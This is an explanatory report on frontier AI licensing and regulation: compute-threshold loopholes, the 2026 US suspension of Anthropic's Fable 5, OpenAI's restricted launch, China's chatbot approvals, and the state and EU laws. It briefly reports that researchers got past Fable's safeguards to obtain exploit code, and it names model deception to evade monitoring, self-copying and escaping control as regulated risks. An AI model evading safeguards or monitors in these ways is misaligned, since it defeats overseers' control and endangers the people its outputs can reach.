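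Even with a reliable rate, regulators would have to decide which way to move the threshold. Heim and Koessler give better algorithms as a reason to lower it, and two reasons to raise it: evidence that the models just above it are harmless, and the growing number of small developers that cross it as computing gets cheaper. The choice depends on what the license is for. If it is meant to cover the most capable models of the day, the threshold has to rise with them. Supervising a particular ability, such as helping to design a pathogen, requires a falling threshold that will eventually reach small laboratories, so a single threshold cannot serve both purposes.

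### Getting under the line

Developers can get a more capable model without crossing a compute threshold or waiting for better algorithms. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines several ways to do this and proposes a rule for counting compute in each case.

A developer could stop the main training run, called pre-training, just below the compute threshold and then heavily fine-tune the model, which means training it further on selected data. Biden's order did not make clear whether the compute used for fine-tuning counted toward the threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos cite evidence that fine-tuning improves a model's general performance by about 2% once it uses 14.4% of the original compute, so they would count fine-tuning compute when it exceeds 15% of the original.

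In distillation, a developer trains a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this can save up to about 90% of the compute, and they want regulators to adjust for the saving. A model distilled with 2 × 10^25 FLOP could then count as if it had used 2 × 10^26. The Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, as New York's legislature passed it in 2025, simply covered models distilled from other covered models. Both rules require the regulator to know which model the new one was distilled from.

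Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training rewards the good ones, has made training compute harder to count. In 2024 Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training, partly because fine-tuning usually added about 1%. That September OpenAI released o1, which relied heavily on reinforcement learning to reason before it answered. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) reports industry estimates that training after the main run had reached 10% to 20% of the total, with more growth expected, which weakens the case for counting only pre-training. A smaller version of o1, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, although it almost certainly used less than 10^26 FLOP.

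Models like o1 also improve when they have more time to think about a question, which uses compute at run time, after training has finished. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual run-time compute can replace about 99% of the training compute. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives the example of a capability that would normally need 10^26 FLOP of training but might need only 10^24 with enough run-time compute. None of the EU, US and UK thresholds that Ansari reviews counts run-time compute.

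Pistillo and Villalobos would include run-time compute in the total. But a developer cannot know before training how long its customers will run the model on each problem, and if the weights are open, anyone who downloads them can decide. Counting run-time compute would therefore remove much of the certainty that makes a compute threshold attractive.

Splitting a run among several data centers hides the total compute from the cloud companies but does not reduce it, so a law that adds up all the compute still applies. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the EU, the US and the UK all rely on developers' own figures and have no independent technical means of checking them. A developer can reduce the total by splitting the run over time, training a small model first and then adding parameters to it. Pistillo and Villalobos put the reduction at 20% to 76%.

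Honest developers would have trouble with the definition too. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include the compute used to generate artificial training data, or work repeated after a crash. If a model kept learning after release, its total would also keep growing. A legislature could answer these questions, but states might answer them differently, and each answer would give companies a new way to stay just below the threshold.

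### Moving lines, capability tests and company size

One fix is to define the threshold relative to the largest existing model. In the last row of Kumar and Manning's forecast, a threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run would catch 14 to 16 new models a year, so the agency's workload would stay roughly constant. But developers would find it harder to tell whether they needed a license, because they would have to know how much compute their rivals had used, which rivals often keep secret. Kumar and Manning suggest fixing the threshold for three months at a time, but many training runs last longer than that. A relative threshold would also stop covering smaller developers as the largest training runs grew, even if their models were as dangerous as those that needed a license a year earlier.

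A fixed compute threshold with regular reviews is easier to follow than one that adjusts automatically. The European Commission can amend the EU threshold, and California's Department of Technology must assess the state's definition of a frontier model by January 1, 2027. An early draft of SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have made the adjustment automatic. It covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2024. This would have kept up with better algorithms, but a small developer would have had to predict its model's performance to find out whether the law applied. The final bill went back to fixed amounts of compute and added a minimum training cost of $100 million.

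Capability tests measure danger more directly than training compute does. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that compute is too poor a proxy for risk to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead, and that regulators should instead consider what a model can do and how likely it is to cause harm. A capability test could also cover a small company with a dangerous model. But nobody can run one before the model exists. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that developers have a reason not to look for dangerous abilities if finding one brings them under the law.

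Heim and Koessler avoid this problem by using compute to decide which models get scrutiny and capability tests to decide which safety measures those models need. *Certified Safe* takes roughly this approach. A large but harmless model still has to go through the process, though it should face fewer conditions. Dangerous models below the compute threshold are still not covered.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would replace the model-based trigger with an entity-based one, which applies duties to a company based on its size or spending. Their sample text covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They count five to ten US firms at the frontier. How a company divides its compute between pre-training, reinforcement learning and run time would not affect whether it is covered. The law could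 also deal with dangers that do not come from any single model, such as the theft of a secret training method.

The drawback of a spending test is that it would exempt a startup that spent $200 million on a dangerous model. Ball and Ramakrishnan regard the exclusion of small companies as an advantage, because it protects startups and lets a regulator with few experts concentrate on the biggest developers. That is reasonable while only the biggest developers can build the most dangerous models. If efficiency improves at the rate Ho and colleagues estimate, smaller companies could build them within a few years, and the spending threshold would then need to fall, just as a compute threshold would.

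Companies could also easily dispute what counts toward the spending test, because the sample text covers research aimed at abilities "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition". Another problem for licensing is that the test identifies a company but not the activity that needs permission. A large developer trains many small experimental models, and an agency could not approve each one. The agency would have to license the whole company, as Jayapal proposes, or keep a compute threshold to decide which training runs need approval.

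California already combines a compute test with a revenue test. Its law applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and reserves the heavier duties for those with annual revenue over $500 million. Revenue is easier to audit than research spending, but a well-funded laboratory can train very large models before it has much revenue.

The EU relies on officials' discretion to catch dangerous models below its compute threshold. ESM3 is a biology model trained with 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of that threshold. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could still designate it as posing systemic risk, because the AI Act allows designation based on capabilities or impact. A licensing agency could have a similar power, but small developers would then be unsure whether they will need a license. If the agency used the power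 only after examining a finished model, it could still block the release, but it would be too late to impose conditions on the training.

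## What happened where governments already control AI releases?

The United States has no licensing law for frontier AI, but in June 2026 federal officials took one company's newest models off the market and limited the launch of another's. Critics call this de facto licensing, meaning that the government controls releases as if a licensing law existed. China has required approval for public chatbots since 2023, under published rules and for different reasons.

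### An order that ruled out licensing

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, asks developers who volunteer to give the government up to 30 days of access to new models. Two months earlier, Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, an early draft of the order would reportedly have made government vetting mandatory, and a later draft asked for 90 days of access.

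Under *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", based on a classified test of their hacking abilities. A developer can ask whether an unreleased model qualifies, let officials examine it, and work with them to choose the "trusted partners" who get early access. Section 3(c) states that nothing in Section 3 authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

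That disclaimer limits only what Section 3 authorizes. Another clause leaves every agency's existing legal powers intact, including the Commerce Department's power over exports. The order also creates no rights that a company could enforce in court.

### Eighteen days without Fable

On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

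The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company not to give any foreign national access to either model without a license, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. He didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). The law firm HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. The company disabled both models for all customers.

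Anthropic later learned more about the reason. Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards and used it to identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tried could produce the same demonstration, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. If so, the method gave attackers nothing new, but Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a strong interest in the result.

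Access came back in two stages. On June 26, Lutnick wrote that talks with Anthropic had "yielded significant progress" and dropped the Mythos 5 license requirement for a list of approved organizations, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable remained unavailable. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes a June 30 letter in which he told the company that neither model needed a license anymore. Fable became publicly available again the next day.

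By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also interrupts harmless programming work more often. Anthropic promised to give officials early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, assign staff to help with the testing, and supply computing power for government research. Most of these commitments extended existing cooperation, but they closely match the voluntary cooperation sought in the executive order.

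### Why Americans lost access too

The Commerce Department can tell a company in a private letter that a particular export now needs a license, without first publishing a rule. Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter. Just Security notes that officials have used such letters fairly regularly for sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. An export control would not normally affect customers within the United States.

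Export law also covers some transactions inside the country. If a company in the United States releases controlled technology to a foreign person there, the law treats the release as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. The letter applied this idea to chatbot use. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because Anthropic would also have had to exclude foreign nationals in the United States, such as a Canadian visiting Ohio and some of its own engineers. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it could comply only by blocking all users.

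The legal basis was doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds no precedent for treating an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. In three opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had advised companies that using software over the internet was not an export. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests it didn't already have that power. Lutnick also relied on a regulation about military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, but his letter covered foreigners from every country.

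Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers what may have been the government's best available defense, that access would let a foreign laboratory distill the model. The essay responds that the regulations exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, from deemed exports, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. If the possibility of reconstruction doesn't make object code a deemed export, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make a chatbot's answer one.

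No court decided whether the directive was lawful. Anthropic negotiated instead of suing. Legion, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 over losing access to Fable, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). It argued that the directive exceeded the government's authority. Legion dropped the suit once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from the firm that represented Legion.

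### What officials gave as their reasons

The fullest official explanation came in July, when Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export bureau, testified to a House committee. Members asked him about a report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House. Kessler would not confirm it and said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, as S&P Global (2026) reported. He said the Center for AI Standards and Innovation did the government's assessment work. According to Anthropic, researchers at the same center agreed that Fable's safeguards were extraordinarily strong before and after the change. Both accounts can be true, because a model can have excellent safeguards and still be too dangerous if they fail, but nobody outside the government can check its reasoning without seeing the assessment.

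Kessler also confirmed that the letter had not gone through an interagency review. The departments of State, Defense and Energy review applications for export licenses, but they do not have to approve a letter that requires a company to get one. One department could therefore restrict Anthropic quickly, while Anthropic faced a slower process to get a license.

An unnamed official had given Axios a different reason in June. The official said the administration had tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to hold back the new models and wanted them locked down until the government had strengthened its own computer security. That argument has little to do with the Amazon technique and would justify delaying any model that was good enough at hacking, whatever its safeguards.

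Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House had already asked Lutnick for the evidence. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked twelve questions, including whether other public models had the same capability, whether officials had first given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem, what would get the restriction lifted, and who would decide. A licensing statute would normally specify the last two before anyone applied.

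### OpenAI's staggered launch

While Fable was unavailable, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the government had asked a US company to restrict a model before launch, although that seems to conflict with the official's claim about Anthropic.

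OpenAI agreed, and on June 26 it opened GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Axios reported that the government had approved each company's participation, while OpenAI wrote only that it had "shared" their participation with the government. The difference matters because approving customers is something a licensing authority does. Although OpenAI complied, it said it did not want this kind of access process to become the "long-term default", as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI launches a limited preview of GPT-5.6*.

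On July 7, a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a general launch (*Scoop*, 2026). OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9, ending a restriction that had lasted 13 days. In an interview reported by Fortune (2026), Sam Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Neither the company nor the government published the standard that the model had to meet.

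### A framework that only some developers have seen

The executive order gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary framework, and they finished in early August. A White House official confirmed this but did not describe the framework's contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House had still not published the framework on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

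It makes sense to keep some of the framework secret, because a published hacking test would help developers train their models to pass and might give attackers ideas. Those reasons don't apply to deadlines, the method of choosing trusted partners, or what a developer can do if it disagrees with a finding. Secrecy also affects competition. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the large companies had read the framework while open-source developers had mostly been left out, and that a coalition from the left and right wanted it published.

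The agency best placed to do the testing has meanwhile weakened. The center that Kessler cited, since renamed to include "Super Intelligence", has $10 million a year and no permanent leader, and it has stopped publishing its research. Former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office (Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026)). Closer ties might bring the center more money and influence, but they also make it harder for outsiders to tell technical findings from political ones.

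The administration has since added a voluntary accord with six large technology companies. At a meeting on December 3, the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to adopt minimum internal controls by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These commitments cover how the companies supervise their own models and do not require government consent for a release.

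### Three critics and what they want

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, concedes that the controls on Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Its objection in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* is to the president's unchecked discretion. He could deny a release to a company he disliked, or give one political party early access to a powerful model before an election, and do either in secret. The think tank offers these as possibilities and doesn't claim that they have happened. It wants Congress to write clear requirements for frontier models and perhaps let the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure, judicial review and a possible congressional override. (Pending bills would create a formal power to stop a model.)

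In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) opposes drug-style approval for AI. He considers the current arrangement even worse, calling it a "licensing system in disguise". The Food and Drug Administration has to tie its decisions to specific risks and give reasons a company can challenge, whereas Anthropic had to bargain in private with the people who had restricted it. Londoño wants a statute too, but one limited to significant risks, with firm checks on the regulator.

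Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* takes the opposite view of licensing, accepting that dangerous models probably do need government oversight. But it objects that the government used no formal tests or agreed thresholds, and restricted the model only after customers had begun to rely on it. It also argues that officials knew Anthropic could comply only by shutting everyone out. The remark to Axios about locking the model down supports that reading but does not prove it.

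Anthropic's position is close to Transformer's. The company believes the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent statutory process, and argued that the June directive did not meet that standard.

All these critics worry about retaliation because the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk earlier in the year, after a dispute over military uses of its models. In August Judge Rita Lin ruled that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism, according to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*. The ruling concerned a different department and measure, so it is not evidence that Lutnick also acted to punish criticism, but it does show why a promise of good faith would not satisfy people who distrust the administration.

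### Were the controls justified, or voluntary?

There is a reasonable case for the June 12 letter. Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, and that Fable 5 is the same model behind stronger safeguards. The company had also warned that someone would probably find a general way around those safeguards eventually. Officials who had just learned of a partial bypass could not know how far it would go, and a two-week interruption does much less harm than a successful attack on a power grid or a bank. Despite its legal doubts, Mayer Brown sees a factual basis for the fear that foreign military intelligence services would use the models.

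This argument is strongest for the first few days. Once testers had shown that weaker models could do the same things, keeping Fable offline protected nobody from the reported technique, and the remaining justification was the general one of gaining time for government security.

The claim that the system is voluntary rests on the order's text, which sets no penalty for staying out. OpenAI accepted a request, though no law required it to. Reddy, in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, thinks developers are unlikely to ignore the framework and bet that the government won't escalate. Because the test is classified, a developer has to approach the government to learn whether its model is covered, and early access for trusted partners gives companies a commercial reason to take part.

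Kessler's testimony makes refusal look even riskier. Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next laboratory to come forward. Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's pathway. A company can still refuse, but it has to plan for the possibility that it might receive another letter. "De facto licensing" therefore fairly describes the pressure on the largest developers in the summer of 2026, though it is unknown whether that pressure would survive a lawsuit.

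### China's approval of public chatbots

China openly regulates releases through its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023. The measures require a security assessment and a filing with the authorities for any generative AI service offered to the public that could influence public opinion or mobilize people. In practice, this covers most general-purpose chatbots. The requirements apply regardless of how much compute was used in training, but a company that builds a model without offering it to the public in mainland China is exempt.

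The provider tests its own service, then submits the results to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The national office makes the final decision. A technical standard from February 2024 sets out the tests, and the national standard that replaced it in November 2025 follows the same approach. Under the 2024 version, the provider draws a sample from a bank of at least 2,000 questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The service must refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions. It must also refuse no more than 5% of a sample of permitted ones, so a provider cannot pass with a chatbot that refuses to discuss anything sensitive. Reviewers also check a random sample of 4,000 items from the training data, at least 96% of which must be free of prohibited content.

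The regulator had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024 and 346 by the end of March 2025. The measures set no deadline for the assessment. Baidu unveiled its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023 and opened it to the general public at the end of August, in the first group of approvals. Officials still had discretion even though the pass marks were published. One Chinese developer told the Financial Times in 2024 that it failed its first attempt without a clear explanation, and that the whole process took months.

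The standard lists 31 risks, starting with threats to state power and national unity and including discrimination, breaches of trade secrets and violations of privacy. Under the standard, providers should also pay attention to AI that deceives people or copies itself, but there is no pass mark for either. Proposals such as *Certified Safe* would test whether a model could help someone build a weapon or escape its developer's control. A chatbot could meet every numerical requirement in the Chinese standard and still be dangerous in those ways, and a safe one could fail for discussing the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. China's experience is therefore more useful as evidence about administration than about safety. A regulator can process hundreds of applications when the test is a standard set of questions, but evaluating a model's most dangerous abilities takes far more work per model.

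### Speed, and who can check the decision

The US government acted three days after Fable's release, much faster than any licensing board could have finished a full review. It did so by skipping steps that let others check a decision, such as published criteria, written reasons and review by other departments. A statute could keep some of that speed by allowing an emergency suspension and requiring reasons and a hearing soon afterward. The Center for American Progress proposes roughly this.

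Ordinary lawsuits would add little protection against short restrictions. Legion's case lasted only days before the government lifted the controls, which removed the reason for the lawsuit. Anthropic waited about six months for Judge Lin's ruling on the Pentagon's measures. HSF Kramer suggests that companies may do better to cooperate than to sue. That may be sound advice for each company, but if they all follow it, no court will define the limits of the government's power. A licensing law would need its own fast appeals process.

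Neither country has tested the kind of licensing its advocates want, because both left training alone and intervened only at or after release. The US episode involved two developers and lasted less than a month, and nobody knows whether it prevented an attack. No regulator had announced standards in advance, so the disorder of June 2026 is stronger evidence against improvised control than against a statute that Congress has debated and courts can interpret. Even under a statute, someone would have to judge whether a particular model is safe enough, and in both countries outsiders could see less of that judgment than of any other part of the decision.

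## What do statutory rules require, and how are they enforced?

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have all passed statutory rules for frontier AI. None of these laws requires an official to find a model safe enough before its developer can release it. California's law was the first in the United States, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

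### Larkfield in California

Larkfield, the imaginary developer that needed a board's approval before training under *Certified Safe*, could train its model in California without approval. Suppose it has annual revenue of $2 billion and plans the same model, with 3 × 10^26 FLOP. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to Larkfield once it starts training a model that it intends to train with more than 10^26 FLOP. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which Biden's order had not made clear. Because Larkfield's revenue exceeds $500 million, it also has the heavier duties that SB 53 places only on large developers.

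The main requirement is to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how the company manages catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers a model that gives expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control. Larkfield's framework has to address ten topics, such as how the company decides whether a model is dangerous and how it protects unreleased weights from theft.

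When Larkfield releases the model, it must publish a report that summarizes its risk assessments and their results. Nobody outside the company has to see the report before release day. Larkfield must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless it sets another reasonable schedule.

Larkfield must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, legislators narrowed some categories of incident to those that result in harm. The theft of Larkfield's weights therefore doesn't count until it leads to death, injury or a catastrophe, when a warning is of little use. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts even if no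 one is injured, but only if it happens outside a test and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

SB 53 gives officials no right to test the model or inspect the company, so enforcement relies partly on whistleblowers. Employees who work on the risk of critical incidents can report dangers and violations to the Attorney General, and Larkfield may not retaliate. If a dismissed employee sues and shows that the report contributed to the dismissal, Larkfield must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

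Only the Attorney General can sue over the other duties, for up to $1 million per violation, and this penalty applies only to large developers. A developer with $400 million in revenue must publish a shorter report and disclose incidents, but SB 53 sets no fine for failing to do so.

### A published plan and a safety standard

SB 53 requires Larkfield to follow its own plan but doesn't set a level of safety that the plan must reach. Larkfield decides which capabilities are too dangerous and what to do about them. It can also change the plan, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A drug law like this would let each manufacturer choose its own limit for impurities, publish it, and pay a fine for exceeding it. Because a company can be penalized for breaking its own plan, promising more exposes it to more legal risk.

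New York's original bill came closer to setting a standard. It would have prohibited a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as 100 serious injuries, according to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*. The developer itself would have determined whether the risk was "unreasonable", which is a vague term. Still, a developer could have broken the rule by releasing a dangerous model even if it had done all the required paperwork.

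Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and the amendment became law in March 2026, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*. The replacement text, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, contains no such ban and closely follows SB 53. The amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. California's legislators had already cut their own maximum penalty from $10 million.

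The EU's AI Act formally requires more. The provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk must evaluate the model, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*. The provider must also assess and mitigate the systemic risks and protect the model and its physical infrastructure from attack, according to activeMind.legal's *Article 55*. A provider could publish an honest, complete plan and still breach the duty to mitigate, but the article doesn't specify how much risk may remain. Until the EU has a harmonized technical standard, providers can rely on codes of practice to show that they comply, so much of the practical detail comes from those codes.

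A reasonable argument for disclosure rules is that nobody yet knows what a good safety standard would contain. *Certified Safe* could not list the requirements a safe model should meet, and a state legislature is no better placed to write them. Published frameworks at least let outsiders compare companies. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* points to signs of a consensus on this approach, including bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

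### The four laws side by side

The California, New York and Illinois laws share most of their definitions. Illinois's law is SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly). *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2026) describes the remaining differences between New York's and California's laws as minor but meaningful. The EU's compute threshold is one-tenth of the states', and *Article 51* (European Commission) also allows officials to designate a model below it.

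| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 | EU AI Act, systemic-risk models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Training above 10^26 FLOP; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Same as California | Same as California | Training above 10^25 FLOP, or designation by the Commission |
| Main duties | Safety framework, release reports, summaries of internal-use risk, whistleblower protection | Framework, release reports, internal-use summaries, filed disclosure statement | All the duties in the California and New York columns | Evaluate the model, mitigate systemic risks, secure the model |
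| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year | No yearly audit; officials may evaluate the model or appoint experts |
| Incident deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | "Without undue delay" |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
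| Enforcer | Attorney General | Attorney General; a new state office for disclosure statements | Attorney General; the emergency management agency for disclosure statements | European Commission |
| Start | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit January 1, 2028 | Duties August 2, 2025; power to request a withdrawal August 2, 2026 |

### What New York and Illinois add

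Pozza, Scott and White explain in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that New York's law creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can write regulations. The office can consider further reporting requirements, so New York could ask for more information without passing another bill. Large developers will share the cost of running the office.

The New York law creates a registration system for large developers. They may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying their share of the costs. This resembles a license, but the statement only has to identify the company, its offices, its main owners and its contacts, and the law gives the office no grounds for rejecting a developer as unsafe. A developer that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day. Illinois has the same requirement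 and daily penalty, but developers there must renew the statement every year instead of every two.

The Illinois bill passed the state House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July 2026. It requires an annual independent audit, which California and New York do not, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Those states require large developers to describe how they use outside assessors, so the developers decide how much the assessors check.

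In Illinois, the auditor must have technical expertise in frontier-model safety and gets access to unredacted documents. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material departures from the rules, and assesses the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

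Dunne (2026) thinks the three states intended their laws to fit together, with California supplying transparency, New York an oversight office and Illinois the audit. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit as a move from self-reporting toward verification. The auditor does verify that the developer has obeyed the statute and followed its own framework, but it doesn't have to judge whether the framework is strict enough, so a company with a weak framework could pass every year. The developer also chooses and pays its auditor, and it can forbid note-taking or insist that the auditor read sensitive documents on its premises.

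### The enforcement record

As of early December 2026, SB 53 and the EU's frontier duties are in force, but the New York and Illinois laws have not yet taken effect. In Illinois, disclosure statements and whistleblower protections begin in January 2027, and the framework and audit requirements follow a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The law's text gives no later date for incident reporting, so that duty should also begin in 2027.

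No fine under SB 53 or the EU's frontier rules appears to have become public, but that is poor evidence that developers are complying. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services doesn't have to produce its first anonymized summary until 2027. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many incidents, if any, developers have reported.

The European enforcement record is short for another reason. The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not request that a provider fix or withdraw a model until August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 93*. The Commission can start by asking for documents, and the European Commission's *Article 91* provides for a "structured dialogue" with the company before a formal request. These exchanges can remain private. Four months without a public fine would therefore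 not be surprising, even if the Commission had found problems.

### What a fine is worth to OpenAI

A fine deters a company only if it is large compared with what the company gains by breaking the rule. OpenAI's chief financial officer put its annualized revenue for 2025 at over $20 billion, according to Sherwood News' *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026). An annualized figure scales up revenue from a recent period to a full year, so a fast-growing company's actual revenue for that year is lower. The maximum fines below assume revenue of a round $20 billion.

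| Law | Maximum fine | Share of annual revenue | Time OpenAI takes to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, one violation | $1 million | 0.005% | 26 minutes |
| New York or Illinois, a later violation | $3 million | 0.015% | 79 minutes |
| EU | $600 million | 3% | 11 days |

OpenAI's revenue has probably grown a great deal since then. In September 2026 Axios reported, citing unnamed sources, that its annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion. If OpenAI took in that much over a full financial year, the maximum EU penalty for the following year would be $2.1 billion, while the California maximum would still be $1 million.

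Suppose that OpenAI's framework calls for two more weeks of testing, and that releasing the new model immediately would raise revenue by 1% during those weeks. Two weeks of revenue at the $20 billion rate is about $767 million, so skipping the tests would bring in about $7.7 million. A single $1 million fine would not deter this even if the company were certain to pay it. The EU maximum would deter it if the chance of paying were above about 1.3%, because

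$7.7 million ÷ $600 million ≈ 0.013

This sum counts all the extra revenue as profit and leaves out damage to the company's reputation, so it overstates the temptation. California's Attorney General might also count several violations in one launch, since SB 53 has no rule for counting them. In the EU, the European Commission's *Article 101* requires officials to consider the nature, gravity and duration of a breach, so most fines would probably be well below the maximum.

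The state fines suit some duties better than others. A $1 million fine is a good reason for a large developer to publish a framework or file an incident report, since doing so costs it little, but a weak reason to postpone a profitable release.

### Easy to enter, hard to check

Under statutory rules, developers do not have to wait for a license, and California does not need a board of experts to examine each new model before release. A new company can read what the law requires and start training the same day.

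Statutory rules are also general and public. SB 53 sets the same duties for every large developer, and an Attorney General who thinks a company has broken them must persuade a court. This makes it much harder for an official who dislikes a company to delay its model. In June 2026, by contrast, Anthropic learned of its restrictions from a private letter, and OpenAI had to meet an unpublished standard. Because the largest developers operate nationwide, Davis Wright Tremaine expects the three state laws to work as a national standard in practice.

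Most of what the states learn about a model will come from the company that built it. The developer chooses the tests, summarizes the results and decides what to redact to protect its trade secrets or security. SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, though it excuses those that were reasonable and made in good faith. An official who had only the published summary would struggle to tell whether it was misleading. Whistleblowers can help, but the amended New York act has no whistleblower protections of its own.

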